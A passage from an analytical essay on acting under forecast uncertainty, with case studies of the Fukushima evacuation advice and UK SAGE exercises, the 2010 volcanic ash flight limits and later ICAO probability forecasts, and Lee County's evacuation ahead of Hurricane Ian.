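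The worst case also kept changing. On 13 March SAGE thought that a 20 km zone would be effective even after a larger release. Two days later Beddington told British residents that the meltdown and explosion of one reactor could require a zone of at most 50 km, according to Atkinson's notes, *Japan Nuclear Update* (2011). By 18 March Britain had adopted an 80 km zone because its advisers thought that fires or minor explosions might release more radiation than the reactors, according to Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*.

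Beddington had at one point described the reasonable worst case as though it were a limit, adding that "we don't think anything worse is going to happen" (World Nuclear News, *UK advisor reassures on contamination fears*). *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor* (Wright, 2011) reported that events went beyond his most pessimistic forecasts less than 24 hours after he had briefed the Cabinet, and that this delayed the advice to British residents. The Foreign Office then told British nationals in Tokyo and further north to consider leaving, although SAGE had seen no need for them to leave.

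The conclusion about Tokyo held even for a much larger assumed release, probably because the city was so far away. The 20 km zone did not have that margin of distance. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's (2011) summary of a talk by Beddington, American and British experts considered the risk in Tokyo minimal, but French experts did not agree.

### The harm done by evacuation

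More than 146,000 people left their homes because of the accident. By 2013 researchers had observed no health effects of radiation among the public. But the evacuation did serious harm, especially to patients moved without adequate care from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant. French and colleagues cite predictions from research that the effects of stress and upheaval after Fukushima will be significantly greater than those of radiation. For Chernobyl, they cite estimates that the two are of the same order.

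In the cost-loss rule, the cost of acting therefore includes deaths. Under the usual linear assumption, the lifetime risk of fatal cancer rises by about 5 percentage points per sievert, so 10 mSv adds a risk of about 1 in 2,000. If someone is certain to receive that dose, evacuation reduces their overall risk of death only if the risk from the move is below 1 in 2,000. If the chance of receiving the dose is 10%, the risk from the move has to be below 1 in 20,000. A healthy family with a car may well be able to leave that safely, at least if they can return soon, but a bedridden patient who might have to be moved without medical staff almost certainly could not.

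This calculation is crude. Some people in the path of a plume would receive much more than 10 mSv, and contaminated ground would continue to expose those who stayed. But French and colleagues warn that the linear assumption, combined with cautious assumptions about people's habits, may overestimate the harm from low doses. The same dose matters more to a child than to a person of ninety. Even so, an official who orders an evacuation based on the worst case exposes everyone in the zone to the risks of moving, including those the plume would never have reached.

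The 80 km circle has sixteen times the area of the 20 km circle, although much of both is sea. Leaving the larger circle was a fairly easy precaution for the few American or British residents, who could mostly use ordinary transport and had somewhere else to go. Evacuating everyone who lived there would have been much harder. The American advice and the Japanese order could therefore both have been reasonable on the same forecast.

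Sheltering is less harmful than evacuation and works best while the plume is overhead. People can leave afterwards if the ground is contaminated. Some participants in one British exercise asked for a timeline of how the dose would accumulate, so they could compare evacuating before and after the plume passed.

### The first workshop and the reasonable worst case

To study how SAGE would handle an accident in Britain, French and colleagues held a one-day workshop in September 2014 with people the government might call to SAGE in a real emergency. They came from the Cabinet Office, the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Met Office, PHE, the nuclear regulator and seven other bodies. The scenario used an invented reactor at Abbotsbury, on the coast of Dorset, with real maps, population figures and past weather. The reactor's emergency plan required immediate action if radiation at the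 fence exceeded 100 microsieverts an hour, which happened at 8 a.m. in the scenario.

The participants then received information at the pace of a real accident. A forecast shown at noon used data from 10 a.m., because the models take time to run and check. Early predictions put the release at about 2% of the Chernobyl inventory, and later ones were lower. A second system, used by neighbouring countries, produced results that broadly agreed with the British forecasts but differed in detail. None of the material expressed the uncertainty in numbers.

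The clearest finding was that the participants expected to work with one reasonable worst case but disagreed about what it was. In emails after the workshop, one participant wanted a case that would never need raising but was not so cautious as to be useless. Another replied that events can exceed a *reasonable* worst case, since by definition it is not the worst. The second view seems right. If planners leave out the most severe 5% of outcomes, about one accident in twenty will be worse than their case, and a case that nothing could exceed would cover large parts of the country while the release continued.

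Neither side attached a percentile to the phrase. Under the cost-loss rule, each point in the range corresponds to a particular ratio of cost to loss, so without a percentile, readers can't tell how much harm from unnecessary evacuation the users of a worst case are willing to accept.

French and colleagues argue that officials have carried the reasonable worst case over from planning into emergency response, where it may not be useful. Before an accident, it helps officials decide how many iodine tablets to store without spending a disproportionate amount. Once an accident has begun, they have to choose between actions, and a single severe case does not help them compare the results. They might evacuate a small town because it lies in the path of the worst-case plume. If the wind then carries the plume over a smaller village, the villagers receive a much higher dose, and people may be less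 willing to follow the next instruction.

There may also be several worst cases. One wind direction threatens a town, another threatens farmland, and a third threatens an oil refinery that needs about 24 hours to shut down without irreparable damage. A single worst case can leave out the refinery. A severe case also affects how people judge other outcomes. Someone who has just heard that there could have been 12,000 cancers may find 300 likely ones acceptable. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, reliance on a reasonable worst case may have delayed recognition that the virus was much milder.

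There is, however, a good argument for preparing for the worst case. Participants explained that COBR must have resources ready if the accident becomes very bad. In both exercises the advisers decided to move iodine tablets from the national stockpile towards the plant, in case local supplies ran out. This precaution costs little and harms nobody if it proves unnecessary, so it makes sense even when the worst case is improbable. The argument for evacuation is much weaker, because evacuating people unnecessarily harms some of them.

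### Four scenarios without probabilities

French and colleagues proposed that SAGE should see three to five scenarios that together cover the range of possible impacts. Analysts first draw up a table with possible weather in the rows, such as whether a front arrives and whether it rains, and possible source terms in the columns. Four of each would give sixteen combinations, too many to discuss in an hour, so analysts choose a few cells directly. One possible set has a best case, a likely case, two reasonable worst cases with different kinds of harm, and a still more severe case.

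The researchers left out probabilities partly because the operational systems at the Met Office and PHE did not produce them, and nobody was likely to have them for the source terms in the first hours. Probabilities also posed a logical problem, because a handful of exact scenarios covers only a small part of what might happen. Experts could instead give rough probabilities for outcomes "broadly similar" to each scenario, but the project did not test this idea.

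In April 2015 the researchers presented their plans to European specialists in risk and decision analysis. The team had already at least partly considered every approach the specialists suggested. The specialists pointed out that advisers need not discuss an uncertainty that would not change the decision. Robin Grimes, chief scientist at the Foreign Office and a member of SAGE during Fukushima, also supported using several scenarios. He thought that COBR would have time for three at most, and that eliciting probabilities during an accident would be impossible.

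A further workshop followed in November 2015, with Grimes as chair and thirteen people playing SAGE, five of whom had not attended the first. This time the invented reactor stood at Pagham Harbour in West Sussex. A moderate release of 10¹⁴ becquerels of iodine-131 had occurred at 11 a.m., and a second release might follow at 2 p.m. The participants received four scenarios:

| Scenario | Second release (iodine-131) | Weather |
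|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – |
| 3 | large, 10¹⁶ becquerels | steady, front arrives late |
| 5 | large, 10¹⁶ becquerels | front arrives and the wind changes |
| 6 | very large, 4 × 10¹⁶ becquerels | steady, front arrives late |

The group had an hour to prepare its advice to COBR, with 45 to 50 minutes left for discussion. The four scenarios broadened the discussion, according to the researchers and participants' comments. But the group soon dropped scenarios 3 and 5 and treated scenario 6 as its reasonable worst case, even though the presenters had said it was not a bounding case and a participant objected. The group was again relying mainly on one number, though it gave some attention to scenario 1 as the best that might happen.

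The participants dropped scenario 5 early, although it was the only one in which the front changed the wind direction during the second release. They also hardly discussed farming, although the presenters had told them that a very significant share of the country's dairy and arable production could be affected. When a researcher later asked two participants about choosing between a local health risk and a huge economic loss, they said that government would concentrate on health in the early phase.

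The group discussed probabilities anyway. Early on, someone estimated that a second release, if it occurred, was equally likely to be large or very large. Later the group heard that the chance of a second release was about 10%. The chance of a very large release was therefore about 5%, but for much of the meeting the participants seemed to think it was far higher. When one of them noticed the mistake, the group decided that it did not affect their advice, because they had concentrated on the bounding case.

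That was true for the iodine tablets, which would be worth moving at 5% or at 50%, but it would not be true for an evacuation with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, which is justified at 50% but not at 5%. French and colleagues take the episode as a warning that even experts confuse conditional probabilities. It could equally be a reason to give experts the final figure in writing, so that nobody has to multiply probabilities during the meeting. Many participants asked in their questionnaires for some numerical likelihood for the scenarios.

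The evidence for the proposal is limited because the two exercises differed in the accident, the chair, the time pressure and several of the participants, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the scenarios. Vivid scenarios can also seem more probable than they are, so presenting several severe ones might be worse than presenting one. French and colleagues still recommend three to five scenarios, partly because the participants had never received information in this form and might learn to use it.

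The researchers acknowledge that the proposal also fits existing procedures poorly. SAGE and COBR handle epidemics and ash clouds as well as reactor accidents, and they assemble their members on the day. The researchers estimate that 25 to 40% of the experts sent to a real emergency might be inexperienced. Security rules limited the meeting rooms to ordinary office software, so nobody could rerun a plume model to answer a question or show a video of the plume's movement. Most participants thought SAGE should deal with the details of the uncertainty and give COBR clear messages with only broad statements about it.

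Later practice has only partly changed. The Met Office's *10-years of radiological incident response developments since the Fukushima Daiichi accident* describes Joint Agency Modelling, a shared system that gives SAGE a most likely release and a reasonable worst case, the same two types of scenario that SAGE discussed on 13 March 2011. For planning, the Cabinet Office's *Radiation release from overseas nuclear site* refers to a wider set of scenarios, including some beyond the reasonable worst case.

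### The Borssele ensemble

The European research project CONFIDENCE tried to supply the numbers that the British exercises lacked. *Published sets of probability maps of threshold exceedance for scenarios*, by De Vries, Geertsema and colleagues, presents the project's maps for a hypothetical accident at Borssele, a nuclear power plant in the Netherlands. The project scaled the release to a 900-megawatt reactor, almost twice the plant's actual 485 megawatts. Several institutes ran ensembles with their own plume models and calculated the share of runs that exceeded a given level at each place.

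Different models and settings produced different maps. *Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management* (2020) uses the project's comparisons to illustrate how the choice of parameters changes both the predicted plume and the areas where people would need protection. There is little agreement on which plume model or settings to use. An official with a map from only one institute would not see this model uncertainty.

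The calculations were also too slow. *Operationalising an ensemble approach in the description of uncertainty in atmospheric dispersion* (2020) reports run times from several hours to a few tens of hours, but an emergency team needs an answer within about an hour. The researchers shortened individual runs by tracking fewer particles and covering a smaller area, which made no significant difference to the results. They also grouped weather forecasts with similar wind directions. In one test, reducing an ensemble from 650 runs to 380 or 280 had little effect, but 135 runs captured the geographical spread less well. Even the smaller ensembles took more than an hour, though the researchers thought that modelling fewer release heights would reduce the time.

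In another test, which drew weather and source terms at random, most of the results hardly changed after about 40 runs, but the maximum did. More runs tend to produce a higher maximum, so a worst case defined as the highest run depends partly on how much computing time was available. If doses are lognormal with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the highest of 650 runs will typically be about three times the highest of 40.

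The researchers recommend calling the results maps of likelihood or agreement rather than probability maps. The share of runs above a level shows which places are more likely to exceed it, but it is an absolute probability only if the runs are weighted correctly, and nobody can be confident of the weights for the source terms. An official can still use the map to decide which villages to evacuate first, but applying a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 to it directly would be much less safe.

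A forecast for a place on a map also needs more careful definition than one for a river gauge. French and colleagues give the example of a 30% probability that a plume will reach Warwick in the afternoon. A listener might take "plume" to mean any detectable radiation or only a harmful amount. They might also think the plume will certainly arrive and cover 30% of the town.

NKS (2016), a Nordic programme for nuclear safety research, describes a service that gives Danish emergency managers maps of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 90th percentile at a single river gauge is a level that the water might reach, but a percentile map can combine values from different model runs, because each place has its own percentile, and so may show a pattern that no single run produced. Suppose that the wind is equally likely to blow towards any of eight sectors around a plant, and that the plume will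 exceed the action level only in the sector it enters. Each sector has a 12.5% chance of exceeding the level, so the 90th percentile map shows all eight above it, while the median map shows none. An official who evacuates every sector above the level on the 90th percentile map will move people from seven sectors unnecessarily, and one who relies on the median map will fail to evacuate the sector that the plume enters.

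The sector example also shows why a table of totals can mislead. Each run affects one sector, so the affected area is the same size in every run but in a different place. The CONFIDENCE researchers therefore recommend showing maps and numbers together.

Measurements can help to set the share of runs that must agree. In a 2022 comparison with observed peaks of radioactivity, a 16-run ensemble did better than a single forecast when the researchers counted a peak as predicted only if at least three runs (19%) agreed on it. That threshold was based on forecast accuracy and didn't account for the consequences of a false alarm, so it may not be right for deciding on an evacuation.

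Newer work avoids the time limit by doing the calculations before any accident. A module for JRODOS, a decision-support system for nuclear emergencies used in many countries, samples the weather at a site over long periods and runs several plume models on the samples. It then calculates where people would need early protection and marks the areas where the chance of needing it exceeds a threshold set by the user. Its developers have demonstrated it for three representative sites. The results can help a government decide how far from a plant to plan for evacuation and where to store iodine tablets. But because they average over years of weather, officials still need to know the wind direction on the day of an accident.

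## Volcanic ash and the closing of European airspace, 2010

The Met Office developed its plume model, NAME, after Chernobyl to forecast the spread of radioactive material. In April 2010 it used the same model for ash from Eyjafjallajökull, an Icelandic volcano whose eruption stopped most flying in Europe for about a week. Ash from two earlier eruptions, Galunggung in 1982 and Mount Redoubt in 1989, had shut down all the engines of aircraft that flew through it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore recommended that aircraft avoid ash at any concentration. The resulting no-fly zones cost airlines an estimated £1.1 billion, according to *Volcanic ash dosage calculator*.

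Britain had not prepared an alternative. The government had dropped volcanic ash from its assessment of major risks the year before, as The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs* reported.

### From no ash to 2 mg per cubic metre

To apply a rule against flying in any ash, forecasters still had to decide where to draw the edge of the ash cloud on a map. *Operational prediction of ash concentrations in the distal volcanic cloud* (Webster, Thomson and colleagues, 2012) describes how this was done at the London Volcanic Ash Advisory Centre, which is part of the Met Office. Forecasters started from an American table of concentrations at which ash becomes visible, and adjusted the results by judgement. Later calculations of actual concentrations showed that the edge corresponded to a peak of roughly 0.2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air (mg/m³). In practice,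 the rule therefore already had an action level, but it was based on visibility and had little to do with how much ash engines could tolerate.

On 20 April the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, issued new guidance that let aircraft fly through thin ash. A minister later told MPs that the guidance reflected tolerance levels the engine manufacturers had determined, after a review of test flights, and that there was "a level of ash concentration that was consistent with safe flying" (*Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2010). The limit was 2 mg/m³, about ten times the old boundary. IMechE's *Volcanic ash to fly or not to fly* describes later revisions up to 4 mg/m³, and the forecasters' charts came to show three bands: 0.2 to 2, 2 to 4 and above 4 mg/m³.

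Under the British rules that followed, an airline can fly in the middle band only if the regulator has accepted its safety case, according to the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*. This moved part of the decision from the regulator to the airlines. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines cancelled only 900 of the 90,000 flights due in Europe over three days. The eruption and the weather were different from those in 2010, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the improvement came from the new limits.

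### What the engine makers knew

The main evidence in 2010 was Rolls-Royce's "Safe-to-Fly" chart, which plotted past encounters with ash against the concentration the engines had met. Those flights had carried no instruments to measure ash, so most of the concentrations were estimated afterwards. Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack (2016), in *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding of the effects volcanic ash*, concluded that encounters the chart had placed near 2,000 mg/m³ had more plausibly occurred at about 200. The revised estimate put those encounters at about 100 times the 2 mg/m³ limit, rather than 1,000 times.

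AIN (2010) reported in July that engineers were still struggling to understand precisely how ash damages an engine. According to a summary in SOUE News, a speaker at an engineers' meeting saw no experimental justification yet for any of the limit values. That criticism seems fair for 2010, although later work suggests that the 2 mg/m³ limit was cautious for short flights. In a paper for a NATO meeting, two Rolls-Royce engineers estimated that an engine could spend about 50 minutes at 2 mg/m³ without a risk to safety (Clarkson and Simpson, *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*). Some of their evidence came from engine tests in 2015, five years after regulators set the limit.

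Webster and colleagues add that regulators chose the bands after taking advice from engine makers and discussing likely forecast errors. The 2 mg figure therefore combines a judgement about engines with an allowance for forecast error, but how much each contributed is unknown. An airline that adds its own margin for forecast error may count the same error twice, but without that margin it has to trust that the original allowance was large enough.

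### From plume height to peak concentration

Forecasters couldn't measure how much ash the volcano was emitting, so they estimated it from the height of the plume. The height came mainly from a radar at Keflavík airport, which scanned at only a few fixed angles, so its readings had an error of 1 to 2 km. Cloud sometimes hid the plume altogether.

They then converted height into an eruption rate. The formula that the Met Office adopted after the eruption, which gives much the same results as the curve it used at the time, is

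M = 140.8 × H^4.15

where M is the mass emitted in kilograms per second and H is the plume's height above the vent in kilometres. A plume of 6 km implies about 240 tonnes a second and a plume of 7 km about 450, so an error of one kilometre nearly doubles the estimate. The formula is also a rough fit to past eruptions. Even with the correct height, it is off by more than a factor of 3 to 4 in half of cases.

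Most erupted material falls to the ground near the volcano. In case studies, estimates of the share that travels far as fine ash range from 0.05% to 10%, a factor of 200. The Met Office assumed 5%.

NAME then moves the fine ash with the forecast winds. The meteorologist Helen Dacre estimates that such models are accurate to about 100 km horizontally and 1 km vertically. For a narrow ash cloud, a 100 km error can mean predicting clear air where the ash is dense, or the reverse. The model also predicted ash layers about 1,500 m thick at two places in England where laser instruments measured 200 to 300 m. Spreading the same ash through such a deep layer makes the predicted peak concentration five to eight times too low.

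Finally, forecasters had to estimate peak concentrations from averages. NAME averaged the ash concentration over six hours and a box about 40 km by 40 km and 20,000 feet deep, whereas the regulators wanted the highest concentration an aircraft might meet inside that box. The Met Office multiplied the average by 20. Research flights had found peaks typically two or three times the average along a pass through an ash layer, and sometimes five times, but the model averaged over boxes much larger than the layers. After the eruption, the Met Office used thinner boxes and reduced the factor to 10.

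Forecasters chose the 5% and the factor of 20 together to fit the few measurements available. Between about 17 and 19 April, they noticed that measured peaks were close to the model's averages if they assumed that all the erupted ash stayed in the air. Multiplying those averages by 5% and then by 20 leaves them unchanged, so 2% and 50 would have given the same result.

The tuning worked fairly well. Webster and colleagues reran the model and compared its predictions with 168 measured peaks. Almost all the predictions were within a factor of about 30 of the measurements, and the standard deviation of the error was a factor of 4 to 5. The error in the eruption-rate formula alone is slightly larger, with a standard deviation of a factor of 5 to 8 if its errors are lognormal. The total error can be smaller than the error in this one step because tuning removes any error that affects the whole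 eruption equally. The total error would probably be larger in the first days of a new eruption, before anyone has measured the ash.

The comparison also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the reruns used weather analysed after the event. One of the research aircraft avoided places where the model predicted more than 2 mg/m³, so the measurements provide the least evidence about the concentrations that matter most for safety.

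Small corrections to the inputs could still change a forecast greatly. When researchers revised the plume's history, moving its 13 May maximum a few hours earlier raised some predictions for the next day over northern Britain almost fifty-fold. One rose from 0.08 to 1.7 mg/m³, where the aircraft had measured 0.74. The revised history agreed better with measurements overall, but at Chilbolton in southern England it lowered the prediction for 16 April from 1.5 mg/m³, about twice the measured peak of 0.68, to 0.11, about a sixth of it.

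### A forecast of 1 mg against a limit of 2 mg

Suppose the model predicts a peak ash concentration of 1 mg/m³ on a planned route, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and the limit is 2 mg/m³. Assume the true peak follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 mg/m³ and a 90% chance of being between 0.1 and 10 mg/m³.

| What the airline compares with the limit | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
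| Median | 1 mg/m³ | fly |
| Mean | 2.7 mg/m³ | avoid |
| Upper end of the range (95th percentile) | 10 mg/m³ | avoid |
| Exceedance probability | 31% | depends on the required probability |

The median and the mean are both central values, but they lead to opposite decisions. The mean is higher because the error multiplies the estimate. If the estimate is 1 mg, an outcome ten times higher adds 9 mg, while one ten times lower subtracts only 0.9 mg.

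The 31% chance of exceeding the limit also depends on what "a factor of ten" means. The chance is 38% if a factor of ten is one standard deviation, and 28% if it covers 95% of cases. With the errors that Webster and colleagues measured for the 2010 method, the chance is about 33%, or 49% after correcting for that method's tendency to predict too little ash.

Under the cost-loss rule, an airline with a ratio of 0.1 should avoid this route and any other with a predicted peak above about 0.33 mg/m³. To keep the chance of exceeding 2 mg/m³ down to 1%, it would have to avoid any route with a predicted peak above about 0.08 mg/m³. That level lies outside the edge that forecasters drew under the old rule, so the airline would again avoid nearly all the ash.

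That would make sense only if any concentration above 2 mg/m³ were disastrous. A brief encounter with 3 mg/m³ probably causes some engine wear, while a much higher concentration could destroy the aircraft. The probability of exceeding 2 mg/m³ covers both outcomes, so the airline also needs the probabilities of exceeding higher concentrations. On the same assumptions, the chance of more than 10 mg/m³ is 5%. The predicted 1 mg/m³ is also a peak that already includes the Met Office's multiplier, and most of the air on the route should contain much less ash.

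### Dose instead of concentration

A concentration limit takes no account of how long an aircraft stays in the ash. *Dosage*, or dose, is the concentration multiplied by the time spent in it, added up along the route:

D = Σ Cᵢ × Δtᵢ

where Cᵢ is the concentration in grid box i and Δtᵢ is the time the aircraft takes to cross it. In 2017 Rolls-Royce announced a threshold of 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre (g s/m³), valid for concentrations up to 4 mg/m³. An engine reaches that dose after an hour at 4 mg/m³ or two hours at 2.

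An aircraft that flies through ash at 3 mg/m³ for ten minutes receives a dose of 1.8 g s/m³, and one that spends three hours at 1.5 mg/m³ receives 16.2 g s/m³. A limit of 2 mg/m³ would forbid the first flight and allow the second, whereas the Rolls-Royce dose threshold would do the opposite.

There is a physical reason to prefer dose. Clarkson and Simpson explain that ash melts in the engine and sticks to the guide vanes at the entrance to the turbine. The deposit narrows the passage between the vanes until the compressor can no longer push air through steadily, and the engine loses thrust. They describe the growth of the deposit in a simple model, which amounts to

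dm/dt = ζ × C × W/ρ − λ × m

Here m is the mass of the deposit, C the ash concentration, W the flow of air into the engine's core in kilograms per second, ρ the density of the air outside, ζ the share of ash that sticks, and λ the rate at which the deposit breaks off. In a short encounter, little breaks off, so the deposit grows in proportion to the dose, which is C multiplied by time. In a long encounter, it levels off at ζCW/(ρλ). If the concentration is low enough, the deposit stops growing before it can endanger the engine, and the dose overstates the damage.

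In tests, engines suffered more damage the longer they ran in 50 mg/m³ of sand and dust or in about 1 mg/m³ of volcanic ash. But Clarkson and Simpson could estimate both the concentration and the duration for very few of the roughly 239 known encounters in service. Their chart contains 24 exposures, nine of them to sand or dust. They tried to calculate the probability of damage at each dose but had too little data for a definitive result.

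The choice of threshold is therefore open to doubt. The plotted events alone support a safe dose of about 6 g s/m³. Clarkson and Simpson justify 15, close to the announced 14.4, with a model that accounts for deposits breaking off, but outsiders cannot fully check it because many of its details are Rolls-Royce's commercial property. Clarkson and Simpson would also add up an engine's dose across flights until its next inspection, so the same route could be acceptable for one aircraft but not for another of the same type.

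Calculating a dose doesn't remove the forecast error. A patch of thick ash matters less when the airline adds up the ash along the whole route, but an error in the eruption rate raises or lowers the forecast concentration in every grid box together. The peak multiplier will also usually make the calculated dose too high, because an engine accumulates ash at the average concentration along its path, not the peak.

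### Risk charts from 600 runs

Prata, Dacre and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating and communicating ensemble-based volcanic ash dosage and concentration risk for aviation*, tried to give airlines the uncertainty in a form they could use quickly. They ran NAME 600 times to simulate a 16-hour eruption of Katla, another Icelandic volcano, varying nine inputs, including the plume's height, the eruption rate, the share of fine ash and the weather. A 24-hour forecast took less than an hour on a large computer cluster.

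For each place, they sorted the share of runs above a given concentration into three classes: up to 10%, 10 to 90%, and above 90%. They combined these classes with the three European concentration bands in a nine-cell grid and coloured each cell yellow, amber or red. Yellow meant flying as planned and checking new forecasts, amber added extra fuel and engine checks, and red meant considering another route. Each point on the map took the colour of its most severe cell. For example, one point south-west of the British Isles was amber because up to 10% of the runs exceeded 4 mg/m³ there.

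The charts showed risks that a single forecast left out. Over the western British Isles, the standard run predicted ash concentrations below 0.2 mg/m³, but more than 10% of the ensemble runs predicted higher ones. The researchers made a similar chart for dose. On a return flight between New York and London, predicted doses ranged from 4.5 to 2,000 g s/m³, with a median of 160. The warning was red, and the uncertainty hardly affected that decision because over 90% of the runs exceeded the highest dose boundary, 28.8 g s/m³.

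The middle class, which covers the less clear-cut routes, is very wide. It includes both places where 11% of runs exceed a given level and places where 89% do, though an airline with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 should treat them differently. Prata and colleagues chose the boundaries for illustration and expected users to set their own before an eruption.

Like the CONFIDENCE researchers, they call the shares "agreement", not probabilities. One of their choices pushes the shares upwards. They multiplied the eruption rate by a factor drawn evenly from between one-third and 3, which puts three-quarters of the runs above the standard estimate for their plume height. Drawing the factor on a logarithmic scale would have put half of them above it. The colours on the map therefore depend partly on a sampling decision that a pilot would never see. (Whether people decide better with such graphics is a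 question for experiments.)

### The quantitative ash service since 2025

Airlines can now get exceedance probabilities from an official service. ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026) describes forecasts in 5,000-foot layers up to 60,000 feet, at three-hour steps for 24 hours, which the centres update at least every six hours. One data set gives the expected concentration at each point of the grid. A second gives the probability of exceeding 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 mg/m³, and a third turns the expected concentrations into simple outlines of the areas at each of the following levels except "very low":

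| Level | Concentration (mg/m³) |
|---|---|
| Very low | below 0.2 |
| Low | 0.2 to below 2 |
| Medium | 2 to below 5 |
| High | 5 to below 10 |
| Very high | 10 or more |

ICAO's meteorology panel agreed these levels with the aerospace manufacturers' associations. They differ from the older European bands, in which "high" begins at 4 mg/m³. An airline with a safety case for the older medium band would need to check whether that case covers ash concentrations between 4 and 5 mg/m³.

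Nine advisory centres divide the world between them. London and Toulouse have provided the new forecast service since 27 November 2025, and the other seven should follow from 26 November 2026. ICAO currently recommends the service for centres that are able to provide it, and expects to make it a binding standard from late 2030. Centres have to issue the forecasts only for "significant" clouds, those likely to disrupt aviation widely, and may withhold them if the model cannot reproduce the ash's observed movement. AIN's *ICAO introduces new and improved volcanic ash forecast* (2026) reported that the conventional charts would run in parallel until November 2026, but ICAO says the traditional advisories will continue alongside the new forecasts.

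Airlines with approval from their regulator may use the forecasts to plan routes through thin ash. Airlines that still avoid all ash may be able to fly closer to its edge where the probabilities are low. The Met Office's *Clearing the air* estimates that an eruption like Eyjafjallajökull's would now cause half the disruption of April 2010. Some of that reduction presumably comes from the concentration limits that Europe has had since 2010.

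The new forecasts also give volcano observatories a reason to report a range for the plume's height, since the centres can use it to calculate the probabilities. Checking those probabilities will be slow because it requires measured concentrations from many ash clouds. ICAO encourages airlines to consult the engine makers' guidance but doesn't specify how probable a concentration of 2 or 5 mg/m³ must be before a flight changes its route. Two airlines with the same engines and the same forecast could therefore make different decisions, each with its regulator's approval.

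## Hurricane Ian and the evacuation of Lee County, 2022

A coastal county needs most of a day to move its residents, so its officials have to decide while the forecast is still uncertain. Hurricane Ian struck Lee County, on Florida's south-west coast, on the afternoon of 28 September 2022 and flooded Fort Myers Beach to a depth of 10 to 15 feet. The county first ordered people to leave at 7 a.m. on 27 September, although its emergency plan seemed to call for an earlier order.

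### Surge heights and the track cone

Storm surge is the rise in sea level that a storm produces on top of the normal tide. It depends on where the storm crosses the coast and on the storm's speed, strength and size. These are still uncertain a few days ahead, so a single simulation is of little use then. The National Hurricane Center instead generates several hundred alternative storms from its official forecast, varying the track, speed, strength and size by amounts typical of past forecast errors. A flood model then calculates how high each storm would raise the water at each point on the coast.

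Forecasters weight the simulated storms by how common such errors have been. They then publish the chance that the water will exceed a fixed height, such as 6 feet above ground, and the height that has a fixed chance, such as 10%, of being exceeded. Santos and Sharp (2016), in *Tailoring Hurricane-related Decision Support for Varying Risk Tolerances*, write that forecasters receive the probabilities both for the whole storm and for shorter periods within it, since emergency managers must decide both whether and when to act.

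The *track cone* shows only the likely path of the storm's centre. Forecasters draw it from circles around the centre's predicted positions, each large enough to contain about two-thirds of the forecast errors from the previous five years. The cone does not show how high the water will rise, and dangerous surge can occur outside it.

The National Hurricane Center's report *Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023) found that the storm's centre came ashore inside the cone of every forecast. But the surge varied widely over short distances. A sensor at Fort Myers Beach recorded water 12.7 feet above the normal high-tide line, and one at Pirate Harbor, less than 30 miles away, recorded 4.5 feet. Further north the wind blew offshore, and the water in Tampa Bay fell more than 4 feet below its normal low-tide level.

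Ian was also approaching almost parallel to the coast, so a small change in heading could move its landfall far along the coast. If a storm meets a straight coast at a right angle, a 50-mile sideways error in the forecast track puts the predicted landfall off by 50 miles. At 20 degrees, the same error puts it off by about 146 miles.

After Ian, the National Weather Service introduced a version of its surge model in May 2023 that can simulate two storms at once. In August 2024 it began testing a cone map that also shows wind watches and warnings inland. The cone still shows only the path of the storm's centre.

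### The 10% condition in the county's plan

Lee County (2018) used the five-day cone as a trigger for one administrative task. When the county entered the cone, staff stopped processing new applications for its special medical shelters and reviewed the arrangements for people already registered. A separate annex covered evacuation.

Under the plan, a 10% chance of 6 feet or more of water "would indicate the need" to evacuate the most vulnerable areas (CNN, 2022). GBH's *Florida officials face questions over the late evacuation order in Lee County* (2022) identifies these areas as Zone A, which includes the barrier islands, the shoreline and land along the Caloosahatchee River. WPTV's *Lee County leaders, state leaders stand behind waiting to order evacuations* describes a sliding scale on which officials can order an evacuation at that probability. The wording quoted by CNN is stronger than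 "can" but weaker than "must", so it left the county some room for judgement.

This is a complete trigger, with an action level of 6 feet and a required probability of 10%, so whoever wrote it was willing to accept up to nine false alarms for each real surge. But as reported, it does not specify how far in advance the forecast must be made. According to WGCU (2022), the plan covered timing in a separate rule, under which the most vulnerable people on the coast should leave 48 hours before landfall.

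Forecasts appear to have met the 10% condition by 11 p.m. on Sunday 25 September, when the National Hurricane Center first predicted a peak surge of 4 to 7 feet for a stretch of coast that included Lee County's entire shoreline. If 7 feet was a severe case with a 10% chance of being exceeded, the chance of exceeding 6 feet was higher than 10%. If the range was instead a best estimate, 6 feet was well inside it, and the chance was probably higher still. But the range referred to the highest water somewhere along that coast, so the probability at any particular house was lower.

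That day, Weather Service forecasters also gave county leaders a more severe figure, a possible worst case of 10 to 15 feet of surge from Fort Myers to Tampa Bay, according to the local television station Fox 4. Sharp and Santos (2016), in *Hurricane Decision-Making*, argue that managers need both a most likely case and a reasonable worst case, and that without them managers add a few feet to the forecast, much as Grand Forks added 3 feet to its flood outlook. Lee County had a severe figure three days before landfall, so it did not have to guess at a margin, and the figure turned out to be about right for Fort Myers Beach.

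### From the surge watch to landfall

The National Hurricane Center estimates that tropical-storm-force winds (39 mph) reached the area at about 11 p.m. on Tuesday 27 September. The table counts back from that hour in local time and combines the centre's records with Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023).

| Local time | Hours before the winds | Forecast or decision |
|---|---|---|
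| Sunday, 11 p.m. | 48 | Surge watch; peak of 4–7 feet forecast for Lee County |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | 32 | 48 hours before the actual landfall |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | 30 | Surge warning; forecast still 4–7 feet |
| Tuesday, 5 a.m. | 18 | Hurricane warning |
| Tuesday, 7 a.m. | 16 | Order for Zone A, parts of Zone B and all mobile homes |
| Tuesday, 8:45 a.m. | 14¼ | Order extended to all of Zone B; county expects 5–10 feet |
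| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | 12 | Landfall forecast for 8 p.m. on Wednesday |
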